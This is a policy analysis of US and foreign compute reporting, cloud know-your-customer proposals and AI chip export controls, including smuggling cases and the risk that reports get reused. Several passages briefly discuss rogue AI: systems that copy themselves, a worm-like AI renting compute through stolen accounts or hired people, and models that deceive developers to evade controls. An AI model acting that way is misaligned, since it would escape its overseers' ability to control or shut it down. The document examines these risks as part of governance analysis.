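The first American measure, Executive Order 13984, was aimed at foreign hackers rather than AI. President Trump signed it on January 19, 2021. Foreign hackers were renting American servers for their attacks, then moving to other servers and destroying the evidence before investigators could get the records. The White House wanted cloud firms to verify the identity of foreign customers and record each one's name, address, national identification number and source of payment, along with the IP address, date and time of each login.

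The firms would keep these files themselves and would not routinely send them to the government. That resembles the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping rules more than its reporting rules.

The order also let the Commerce Department impose "special measures". If the department found reasonable grounds to conclude that many people in a country were using American cloud services for hacking, it could forbid or restrict accounts for customers there. It could do the same to a particular foreign customer or reseller. Before imposing either measure, the department had to consult the State Department, the Treasury, the Attorney General and others, and consider the effect on foreign policy. These provisions are so close to section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act that the drafters probably borrowed them from it.

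The order's legal authority came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions law, and from a national emergency over hacking that President Obama had declared in April 2015. Trump told Commerce to limit outsiders' access to the customer files, but exempted any access consistent with the order and allowed by other laws. Another clause preserved all authorised intelligence, military and law enforcement activities. Police with a subpoena could presumably have used the files in cases unrelated to hacking.

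Trump gave Commerce 180 days to propose the regulations. It took three years, and by then Biden had added AI to them.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI safety, on October 30, 2023. It contained two reporting schemes based on different laws (Federal Register, 2023).

One was for companies in the United States and rested on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, the first year of the Korean War. The Act lets the president direct industry to meet defence needs and collect information from it. Biden's stated purpose was to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. Developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, had to report:

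- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

Until the government had written its own testing standards, developers had to include in their reports any tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, find flaws in software, or influence real or virtual events. They also had to include tests of "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". This is the part of the order most relevant to rogue AI, since a system that can copy itself to other machines is much harder to switch off.

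Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power, whether or not they developed AI.

Biden's executive order let the Commerce Department set the thresholds and supplied provisional ones. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The cluster rule covered clusters housed in one data centre, joined by a fast network, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster could complete a 10^26-operation training run in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. It would take longer in practice because chips seldom run at full speed.

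The other scheme concerned foreigners who rented American compute. Biden directed Commerce to propose a rule under which cloud firms would report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model that could help with hacking. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to report the same information about their own customers. Biden again relied on the sanctions law and the 2015 hacking emergency for legal authority.

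Until Commerce settled on a definition, the order treated any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, on a cluster above the reporting threshold, as a potential hacking tool, without requiring evidence that it could help a hacker. A model for translating contracts, trained by a Brazilian company on rented American servers, would have qualified if it met both thresholds.

The emergency's purpose expanded before anyone had filed a report. Obama had declared it to freeze hackers' property, Trump used it to check cloud customers, and Biden used it to monitor foreign AI training. Each step was defensible, and capable models do help hackers. But Congress had not passed a law on AI reporting, so Biden had to rely on existing statutes, and the stated purposes had to fit them.

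### Two rules that never became final

On January 29, 2024, Commerce published the cloud proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It combined the identity checks ordered by Trump with the reports on foreign AI training ordered by Biden. Cloud firms would have to run a "customer identification program", the same term used for what banks must run under section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act.

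The second proposal followed on September 11, 2024, and covered developers and cluster owners in the United States. According to the version in the Federal Register (2024), they would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to keep filing until it had submitted seven quarterly reports with nothing new. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that a company would first notify BIS that it had crossed a threshold, and BIS would then send it questions. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for models but raised the network speed at which clusters counted to 300 gigabits a second, from Biden's provisional figure of 100.

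The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the proposal partly as a way to further American technological leadership, and in its justification it said far more about the defence industry than about AI escaping control. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software would need the most capable models to remain competitive, so the government had to know how many American companies were building such models or had the hardware to do so. The government could then decide whether to "stimulate development" of the models or support particular types. BIS also wanted to know whether the models were reliable enough for military use, since an accident could kill people, and whether an enemy could disable them. It mentioned self-replication near the end, in a list of test results that would help officials prepare for foreign adversaries and other hostile groups.

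The choice of law probably explains some of this emphasis. The Defense Production Act allows the government to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. If BIS had justified the reports only by the danger of rogue AI, a company could have argued in court that the Act did not cover them. Even officials worried mainly about loss of control would still have had good reason to emphasize military equipment.

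But the justification matters even if lawyers chose it. Industrial policy was one of the rule's stated purposes, so using the reports for it would not have been purpose expansion. Congress had similarly written a broad purpose clause into the Bank Secrecy Act.

BIS promised to treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act. The Act forbids officials to publish or disclose confidential information from companies unless the president decides that withholding it would be against the interest of the national defence. An official who breaks this rule can go to prison for up to a year. The rule mainly limits who may see the information, rather than how officials who already have it may use it. BIS, which would have received the reports, also runs export controls.

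### What did companies report?

BIS started collecting information without a final rule in place. On January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the most powerful models. The September proposal excused companies that had answered the survey in full from reporting the same information again.

This survey is the main compute reporting that took place under the order. BIS treated the answers as confidential, and there is no well-known case of officials using them for another purpose. That is weak evidence that none did, because outsiders would have been unlikely to find out. The stated purposes were also so broad that a second use would be hard to recognise. For example, if an official had used the survey to decide which developers deserved government support, that would have been one of the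 uses BIS described.

Cloud firms never had to report anything under Executive Order 14110, because their duty depended on a final rule that Commerce did not issue while the order was in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. It had lasted less than fifteen months. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce was still instructed to make cloud firms check foreign customers, but no longer to collect reports on AI training. Commerce presumably still has the survey answers.

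### A bank's rules for cloud firms

Egan and Heim had proposed a broader scheme in 2023, openly borrowed from banking. The government would set a threshold, measured in total operations, and revise it regularly as training became more efficient. A cloud firm would have to establish who was behind any customer above the threshold, keep records, look for signs of fraud, and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. It would also have to refuse customers the government had barred. The reports would be more like suspicious activity reports than currency transaction reports, because firms would not necessarily report a large but unremarkable customer.

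Egan and Heim said they aimed to give the public more oversight of the most advanced AI and to close loopholes in export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals because they thought American firms would lose business and China would be pushed to build its own capacity. They preferred to monitor customers and to bar companies on the Entity List from using compute above the threshold. They argued that cloud access is easier to control than a sale, because a cloud firm can cut off a customer at any moment, while a government can't recall an exported chip.

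They also hoped that officials would learn more about AI and be able to check whether companies were keeping their voluntary safety promises, and that the United States would gain leverage to spread its AI standards abroad.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a rogue AI that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire more compute, perhaps to copy itself. Cloud firms might refuse such a model if they had to confirm that every customer was a genuine legal entity. This check would stop a system that tried to open an account in its own name, but it would do less against one that used a stolen account or paid a person to open one.

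The two main aims also require somewhat different data. A government enforcing export controls needs to know which customers are Chinese or have Chinese owners. Guarding against rogue AI also requires knowing about American developers and about models that are already running. Egan and Heim left the compute used to run models out of their proposal, though they thought it might need oversight later. A system that had already escaped would probably be running, not training, so their scheme suits export control better than it suits the search for a rogue system.

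None of this was hidden, and calling it function creep in Koops's sense would be unfair. Egan and Heim argued that a government already acting to keep technology from hostile armies should choose a method that also served public safety.

### What a cloud firm can see from outside

Such a scheme would be much harder to defend if cloud firms had to read their customers' code and data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how much the firms could learn without doing so.

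Suppose a customer rents 8,000 chips for three months. The cloud firm knows who pays the bill, which chips the customer uses and for how long, and it can see basic technical data such as how busy the chips are. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips working together at a steady rate for weeks, constantly exchanging data. When a developer runs a finished model for the public, activity tends to rise and fall with the number of users. Heim and colleagues think a cloud firm could probably use this information to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and to estimate the number of operations used.

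The firm could not tell what data the customer was using to train the model, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without access to the code and data themselves. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but this needs more research.

Cloud firms can spot large training runs more easily than banks could spot terrorists in 2001, because large runs have a recognisable profile. But if a government asked cloud firms to report dangerous models and not just large ones, they would have the same trouble as the banks, because usage data doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

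A developer might also try to evade the scheme by dividing a training run among several cloud firms, much as Luis Pinto spread his withdrawals over several bank branches. This would be harder than splitting withdrawals because the chips have to exchange data quickly, but Egan and Heim expected that cloud firms would need to cooperate to catch it.

A bigger difficulty is that some of the most important developers own their data centres. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover these companies' internal use as well. But one of their main arguments for using cloud firms is that developers may not report honestly about themselves, whereas a cloud firm can check its customer's account. When Google trains a model on its own chips, it would be reporting on itself.

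Heim and colleagues propose that cloud firms secure models against theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules. Enforcement could include shutting down a system that behaves like a computer worm. They suggest that the records could help enforce Biden's order, inform national policy on who gets compute, and measure the environmental effects of AI. Biden's scheme for cloud firms covered only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend it to Americans who used enough compute, because an American company could just as easily produce a dangerous model. They also wanted firms to collect only the high-level data they needed, a limit the Bank Secrecy Act never placed on banks.

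### The European and state laws

Since the revocation, the main reporting duties have come from the European Union and from American states.

| Law | Threshold in training operations | What developers must tell the government | Does this include compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | That a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, within two weeks; serious incidents; technical documents on request | Yes |
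| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; for the largest companies, regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | No |

The European duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers must state in their technical documents how much compute they used, how long the training took and how much energy it consumed. The threshold is a tenth of the American ones, so it covers more models. It is meant to identify models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves and problems of human control among the possible causes.

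California's law took effect in January 2026. It uses compute only to decide which developers it covers, and most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that files a report reveals that it has a model above the compute threshold, but not how far above. The law comes closer to addressing rogue AI than the federal rules did. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and companies must report some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. California officials may pass incident reports to the federal government.

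New York's law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Its oversight office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, adds Illinois to the list of states with such laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right way to begin because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

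How much these laws reveal will depend on how officials apply them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to influence AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

The Trump administration has opposed some state reporting rules. In a December 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025), the president told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws, including any that might force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment.

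### The proposals of 2026

The administration's approach has been voluntary. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may give the government early access to their most capable models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this as voluntary disclosure before public release, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it stops short of a licence. On September 29, six AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes it as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Neither the order nor the accord requires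 anyone to report compute.

In June, Anthropic, a leading AI developer, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework for a binding federal law that would require developers to test their models, publish the results and hire an independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell a federal agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. Compute would initially help determine which developers the law covered. But Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less compute over time, and would eventually replace the compute thresholds with tests of what a model can do. If Anthropic is right, reports triggered by 10^26 operations will miss more and more of the dangerous models.

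Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies should slow AI development enough to keep it safe, but not halt it. He worries mainly that AI systems might improve themselves without human involvement and that people might lose control of them, which is close to the concern that motivates compute reporting. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes Amodei's plan in detail and mentions no duty to report compute, though some parts of the plan would be hard to enforce without compute data.

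| Amodei's principle | What it would require | Need for compute data |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally; disclosure of serious incidents | Some, if regulators want to know whether a company has skipped one |
| Testing | Mandatory tests by the government or licensed testers, with government power to block a model | Little, once testers have the model |
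| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside each company with roughly an employee's access | Little, since they could see the data for themselves |
| Limit on self-improvement | Possibly a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one | Some, to check what the company's chips are doing |
| Pacing | Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Potentially a lot, though regulators could use test results instead |

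The last column is an inference, since a regulator could enforce most of these principles in more than one way. Evaluators inside the known companies might make a separate compute report unnecessary there, but they would not help with a company that nobody knew was training a frontier model. A count of chips and data centres would be most useful in that case. An international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, which some researchers favour, would depend on such counts even more, because governments would not trust each other without them.

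Amodei would combine these rules with strong export controls and blocks on China's remote access to data centres, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. To block that access, cloud firms would have to identify their foreign customers, a requirement Trump first proposed in 2021 to combat hackers.

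## Is oversight of compute already used for export control, industrial policy or law enforcement?

Part of what Amodei asked for on November 30 was already in force. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced AI chips that will go into a data centre serving Chinese companies on a large scale. Chip sellers and data-centre operators must therefore find out who will rent the chips and who owns those customers. BIS issued this rule under export control law. It is also the agency that would have received the reports on AI training under Executive Order 14110.

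Export control already has its own system for overseeing compute, so it doesn't depend on anyone reusing safety reports. The same system also serves industrial policy. Law enforcement uses are harder to find, and most of them concern smuggled chips.

### From the chip's destination to its user

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its first broad controls on advanced AI chips for China on October 7, 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. At first, a licence depended mainly on how powerful a chip was and which country it was going to. BIS later added questions about the buyer, and then about the buyer's customers.

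| Date | Change | What it added to the licence test |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips for China | The chip's performance and destination |
| November 2023 | Headquarters test | Where the buyer or its ultimate parent company is based |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | A tier for each country, and a control on some models' weights |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some chips for China, including Nvidia's H200 | Conditions on American supply, testing and the buyer's own customers |
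| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Who will use the chips over a network |

The headquarters test stopped a Chinese company from avoiding the controls by buying through a subsidiary in, say, Dubai. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* (2026) explains that BIS reminded exporters of this test on May 31, 2026, because many were unsure which rules still applied.

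In its last week, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes three tiers of countries: exports to the first needed no licence, licence applications for the second were likely to be approved, and those for the third, which included China, were likely to be refused. The rule was also meant to limit China's use of data centres in other countries. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

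That left remote access largely uncontrolled. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. As the investor Stephen Wu put it in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), the controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it".

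*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips abroad. The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had drawn attention to the practice. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to let BIS regulate remote access directly. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the bill partly to a perceived gap in the agency's powers.

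The November rule covers much of the same activity under existing law. Renting out a chip is still not generally an export, but shipping one is, and BIS can require a licence for the shipment because of what the buyer plans to do with the chip. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without first asking for public comment.

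### A rule that BIS did not write

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and security staff. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

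The Treasury runs both sanctions and FinCEN, so the department that began using bank reports for foreign policy has now helped write the main American rule on who may use compute. This doesn't prove that its staff modelled the rule on banking law, and BIS already had a similar system for chip buyers. But one part of the rule resembles the Treasury's usual methods, in that the government will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It could thus pressure Malaysia over what a private data centre there does for a Chinese customer, much as it pressured Macau over Banco Delta Asia.

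### How the licence test works

Suppose a data-centre company in Norway orders 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips from an American dealer. It plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Norwegian firm whose ultimate parent company is in Shenzhen.

The dealer first has to work out whether the rule covers the customer. It does, because the rule applies to companies if either their own headquarters or their ultimate parent's headquarters is in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of the more than twenty countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea.

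The dealer then has to consider how much computing power the customer will get. BIS measures this in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, which is above the rule's threshold of 12 million, so the dealer needs a licence. BIS decides each application on its merits.

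The duty depends on what the dealer knows. Under export control law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a dealer can't avoid the rule by declining to ask. If the Norwegian company doesn't take on the Shenzhen subsidiary until a year after the chips arrive, the company needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) stresses that this requirement applies to whoever has the chips at that point, even if they had no part in the original sale.

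The operator could try putting 500 of the chips in Oslo and 500 in Bergen to keep each site well below the threshold. But BIS adds together the chips in "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share work as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS would treat them as one, and to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

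Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, are exempt because BIS doesn't think they pose the same threat.

To comply, an operator has to know a good deal about its customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. The operator also has to track how many chips these customers use across all linked sites, because a customer that starts with 400 chips may later want 800. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* had already advised exporters to identify a buyer's headquarters and parent company before shipping.

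This work is similar to what banks do, and Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says it puts data centres "on the front lines of national security laws". But operators file no equivalent of banks' automatic cash reports. Under the licence test, an operator tells BIS about a customer when it applies for a licence, and otherwise mostly keeps the information in its own files. So for foreign data centres the rule is closer to a know-your-customer rule than to compute reporting.

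### 760 chips and ten years

The threshold of 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, those chips perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second:

760 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.04 × 10^17

A cluster at the export control threshold would have to run for a little over ten years to reach the 10^26 operations at which Executive Order 14110 required a developer to report a model. A cluster of 25,000 chips would need 116 days. The order also covered computing clusters, but only those capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The export control threshold is more than 130 times lower.

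Export control therefore concerns far smaller users than the 2023 safety thresholds did. This fits its purpose, because a rival doesn't need the world's largest model to design a weapon or break into a power company's network. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from training or running advanced models on these chips, and running a model generally takes far fewer chips than training one. Even for training, 760 chips are useful, since in a year they could perform nearly 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold.

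The lower threshold would also be better in one respect than Biden's thresholds for defending against rogue AI, because an escaped system might need only a few hundred rented or stolen chips. But the November rule covers smaller users only if they are from China or another listed country. Whatever its model was doing, an American start-up renting 5,000 chips in Norway would not trigger the licence test.

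### A quarter of the sales

The clearest case of industrial policy is the treatment of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, though not its most advanced. The Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The United States government takes 25% of the revenue from H200 sales to China.

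Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government introduced a tariff on chips at the same performance thresholds alongside the new policy. The tariff is probably how the government collects its share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but most of the chips come from Taiwan and must be tested in the United States before they can go to China, so the government can charge the tariff when they enter the country.

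The licence conditions in the Federal Register also protect American buyers. An exporter has to show that sales to China won't delay orders from customers in the United States or take up factory capacity that those customers need. Its shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it ships to American customers. To apply this limit, officials need to know how many chips the company sells in the United States, so the export control also gives them figures on the domestic market.

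Other conditions concern security. The Chinese buyer must check its own customers so that no banned company can use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the laboratory can test a sample from each batch, and no company based in China or another listed country may control it. These tests check the hardware and do not assess whether an AI model is safe.

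Kenyon (2026), in the financial crime newsletter *For Compliance Teams*, cites approvals granted between December 2025 and May 2026 for sales of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Some of the chips may not have reached China. The conditions have held up shipments, and Beijing is reportedly reluctant to let Chinese companies buy H200s while its own chip industry is growing.

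If the H200 was too powerful to sell to China in 2025, it was just as powerful in 2026, and the payments the government began to receive from its sale did not make it less dangerous. Officials could reply that the chip had fallen behind newer ones and that the other conditions on its sale reduce the risk. They may be right, but the government now earns more when it approves more licences, which gives it a reason to judge the risk leniently.

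### The exemption for American companies

The November rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly.

Suppose an American cloud firm and a Malaysian one both want to install 10,000 chips near Kuala Lumpur. The Malaysian firm has to wait while BIS considers its supplier's licence application, and BIS may refuse. The American firm can get its chips as soon as they are available. Over time this could win American cloud firms a good deal of business in a fast-growing region.

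The security argument for the exemption is that the government can more easily investigate and punish a company based in the United States. However, Kenyon cites a CBS News report that Nvidia was selling its most advanced chips to companies that were American-owned on paper but under Chinese control.

The monthly reports are the nearest thing the United States now has to routine compute reporting. They give a federal agency information about shipments of advanced chips to American companies' data centres in five countries. Biden's safety scheme never established regular reporting through a final rule. The purpose of the monthly reports is to show that chips have not gone to China.

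Supporters of the rule are open about its competitive aims. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). BIS gives security as the reason for the rule but also wants the rest of the world to adopt American technology. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as part of an economic and military struggle with China. Security policy and industrial policy are hard to separate here.

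### Smuggled chips

Shipping controlled chips without a licence is a crime, and prosecutors have brought cases against smugglers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The department described false shipping papers and more than $50 million in payments from China. Smuggling investigators rely on customs and bank records and have little need to know what anyone computed on the chips.

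The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. 정 (2026), in *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나*, summarises a Financial Times investigation for a Korean news site. The suspected route began with Inspur, a Chinese server maker. BIS put Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023 but did not list its American affiliate Aivres, which could still buy from Nvidia. In the twelve months from December 2024, a Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of products from Aivres. Sources told the Financial Times that many of the chips went on to China.

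Nvidia asked large buyers for at least three years of company records and evidence that most of their owners and managers were not Chinese nationals. Megaspeed had a corporate history to show because it had grown out of a Chinese games company's foreign business. Nvidia's checks revealed little, and they resemble what the November rule requires of data centres, which is a reason to doubt that the rule will work.

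BIS learned more by visiting a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024, where its officials found advanced chips still in their boxes. They took this as a sign that someone meant to move the chips to China. Reports on how much computing the site did could have raised the same suspicion sooner, because boxed chips perform no operations and a site with billions of dollars' worth of chips should be doing a lot of computing. Compute reports would therefore be useful to smuggling investigators, even if a government had originally required them for safety.

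The investigation names a senior figure in the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that the Treasury sanctioned in October 2025 as a criminal organisation involved in online fraud and money laundering. The Prince Group denies any part in smuggling chips, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed and its affiliates in 2025. If the allegation is true, the same people could appear in bank reports as suspected launderers and in chip records as suspected smugglers, and investigators would want to search both.

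Megaspeed became a political issue in November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the remote access rule the first policy response to the scandal. Officials had been studying remote access since at least August, so the scandal may have affected the rule's timing more than its content. According to AFP's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged that people were smuggling the company's chips abroad. A year earlier, Nvidia had called a report about smuggled chips at the Chinese company DeepSeek "far-fetched".

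The Treasury has asked Nvidia to explain its sales to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to know who was responsible for following the export rules and how far up the company any knowledge of violations went.

Police interest in cloud customers is much less visible. Investigators can subpoena a cloud firm's billing records in an ordinary criminal case, as they can a bank's, but prosecutors are not publicly known to have used mandatory compute reports against a customer, and hardly any such reports have existed. The BIS review in August was probably the closest thing to a broad official inquiry into cloud customers. It concerned rentals that were legal at the time and led to a new rule.

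### Rivalry came first

Bank reports were first used against tax evasion and other crimes, and only later became a tool of foreign policy. American oversight of compute began with foreign threats. The earliest plan to check cloud customers, in January 2021, targeted foreign hackers, but no rule to carry it out took effect. Export controls on chips followed in October 2022, a year before President Biden ordered developers to report their largest models. The chip controls have since expanded, while President Trump has revoked Biden's order.

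If Congress required compute reports as a defence against rogue AI, it would be adding them to a system that the United States built for its rivalry with China. BIS would be a natural choice to receive the reports because it has the legal powers, relationships with the chip companies and staff who understand the hardware. The officials reading the safety reports would then work alongside those who decide on export licences, so no second agency would need to ask for them. By contrast, the Treasury had to share bank reports with BIS before anyone could use them to find chip smugglers.

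The order also affects what the government already collects. The existing rules require companies to record headquarters, parent companies and owners, but not safety test results or a description of the model. A legislator in a hurry might reuse the existing forms with a few additions, creating a safety system that collects a lot of information about who owns each customer but little about the AI.

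### Is export control a safety measure?

Some people would reject the distinction between safety and export control. BIS justified the November rule by citing the harm that advanced AI could do in hostile hands, including better weapons of mass destruction and coordinated cyberattacks. Johnson also links the controls to growing concern about hacking and the design of biological weapons. If export controls keep such abilities from a hostile army, they make people safer in the ordinary sense.

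Another argument for export control is that it could reduce the risk of rogue AI. Every additional frontier developer is another that could lose control of its AI, and American officials can't inspect or regulate one in China. If a lead over China lets American companies slow down, as Amodei hopes, export control could also give them time for safety, but only if they use the time for that work.

The AI Diffusion Rule connected the two aims more closely than its successor does. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule as giving access to the most advanced models and large clusters of chips to those willing to accept certain safety and security measures. A government could use similar conditions to guard against rogue AI, such as requiring buyers to prevent a model's weights from being stolen or copied out by the model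 itself. The rule's conditions were never tested because it was not enforced.

Export controls could also make safety worse. Huang has warned that they encourage China to develop its own chips. He has an interest in selling more of Nvidia's, but Egan and Heim made much the same point when they opposed a complete ban on cloud rentals. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia depends on a company that American officials can question and cut off from supplies. If the developer instead trains its model on Chinese chips in China, those officials lose most of that information and leverage.

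The rule's effect therefore depends largely on how BIS handles licence applications. If it refuses nearly all of them, the rule will delay Chinese developers, but the United States will learn little more about their work. If it approves some with conditions, it could ask a Chinese customer for the results of tests for dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to copy itself. But BIS's stated aim is to keep advanced computing power away from such customers, and it justifies the rule by citing hostile governments and armies rather than AI systems that escape their developers.

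## How likely is it that reports meant for rogue AI would be reused, and what would limit it?

If Congress required compute reports as a defence against rogue AI, the risk that officials would reuse them would depend a good deal on what information the law required. Reports on large training runs would mainly describe a few companies and their machines, while records of cloud customers' identities would describe far more companies and many people.

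### How compute reports differ from bank reports

The third column below is based on the quarterly reports that BIS proposed in September 2024, and the last column on the customer checks it proposed in January 2024.

| Feature | Bank reports | Reports on large training runs | Cloud customers' identity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files or keeps them | About 335,000 banks and other filers | Probably a few dozen developers and cluster owners | American cloud firms and their foreign resellers |
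| Subject | People and businesses | Companies | Companies, their owners, and people with their own accounts |
| What they reveal | Cash, payments, associates, a bank officer's suspicions | Chips, training plans, security measures, test results | Names, addresses, identification numbers, means of payment, logins |
| Who holds the data | FinCEN, with search access for 464 agencies | The agency that receives the reports | The cloud firm, until an official asks |
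| Who could sue | In practice, hardly any customer | The reporting company | The cloud firm, and perhaps the customer |

In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, knew of 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. They came from twelve developers, seven of them American. If thirty companies filed every quarter, BIS would receive 120 reports a year, about as many as FinCEN receives from financial firms every two and a half minutes.

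These small numbers weaken one of the forces that drove the reuse of bank reports. A detective with a suspect's name has a fair chance of finding it among tens of millions of bank reports, but almost none of finding it in 120 reports about Google and its competitors, so hundreds of agencies would have little reason to ask for access. But officials could easily read every compute report, which they have never done with bank reports. Each compute report would also contain valuable secrets, such as what a company plans to train over the next six months.

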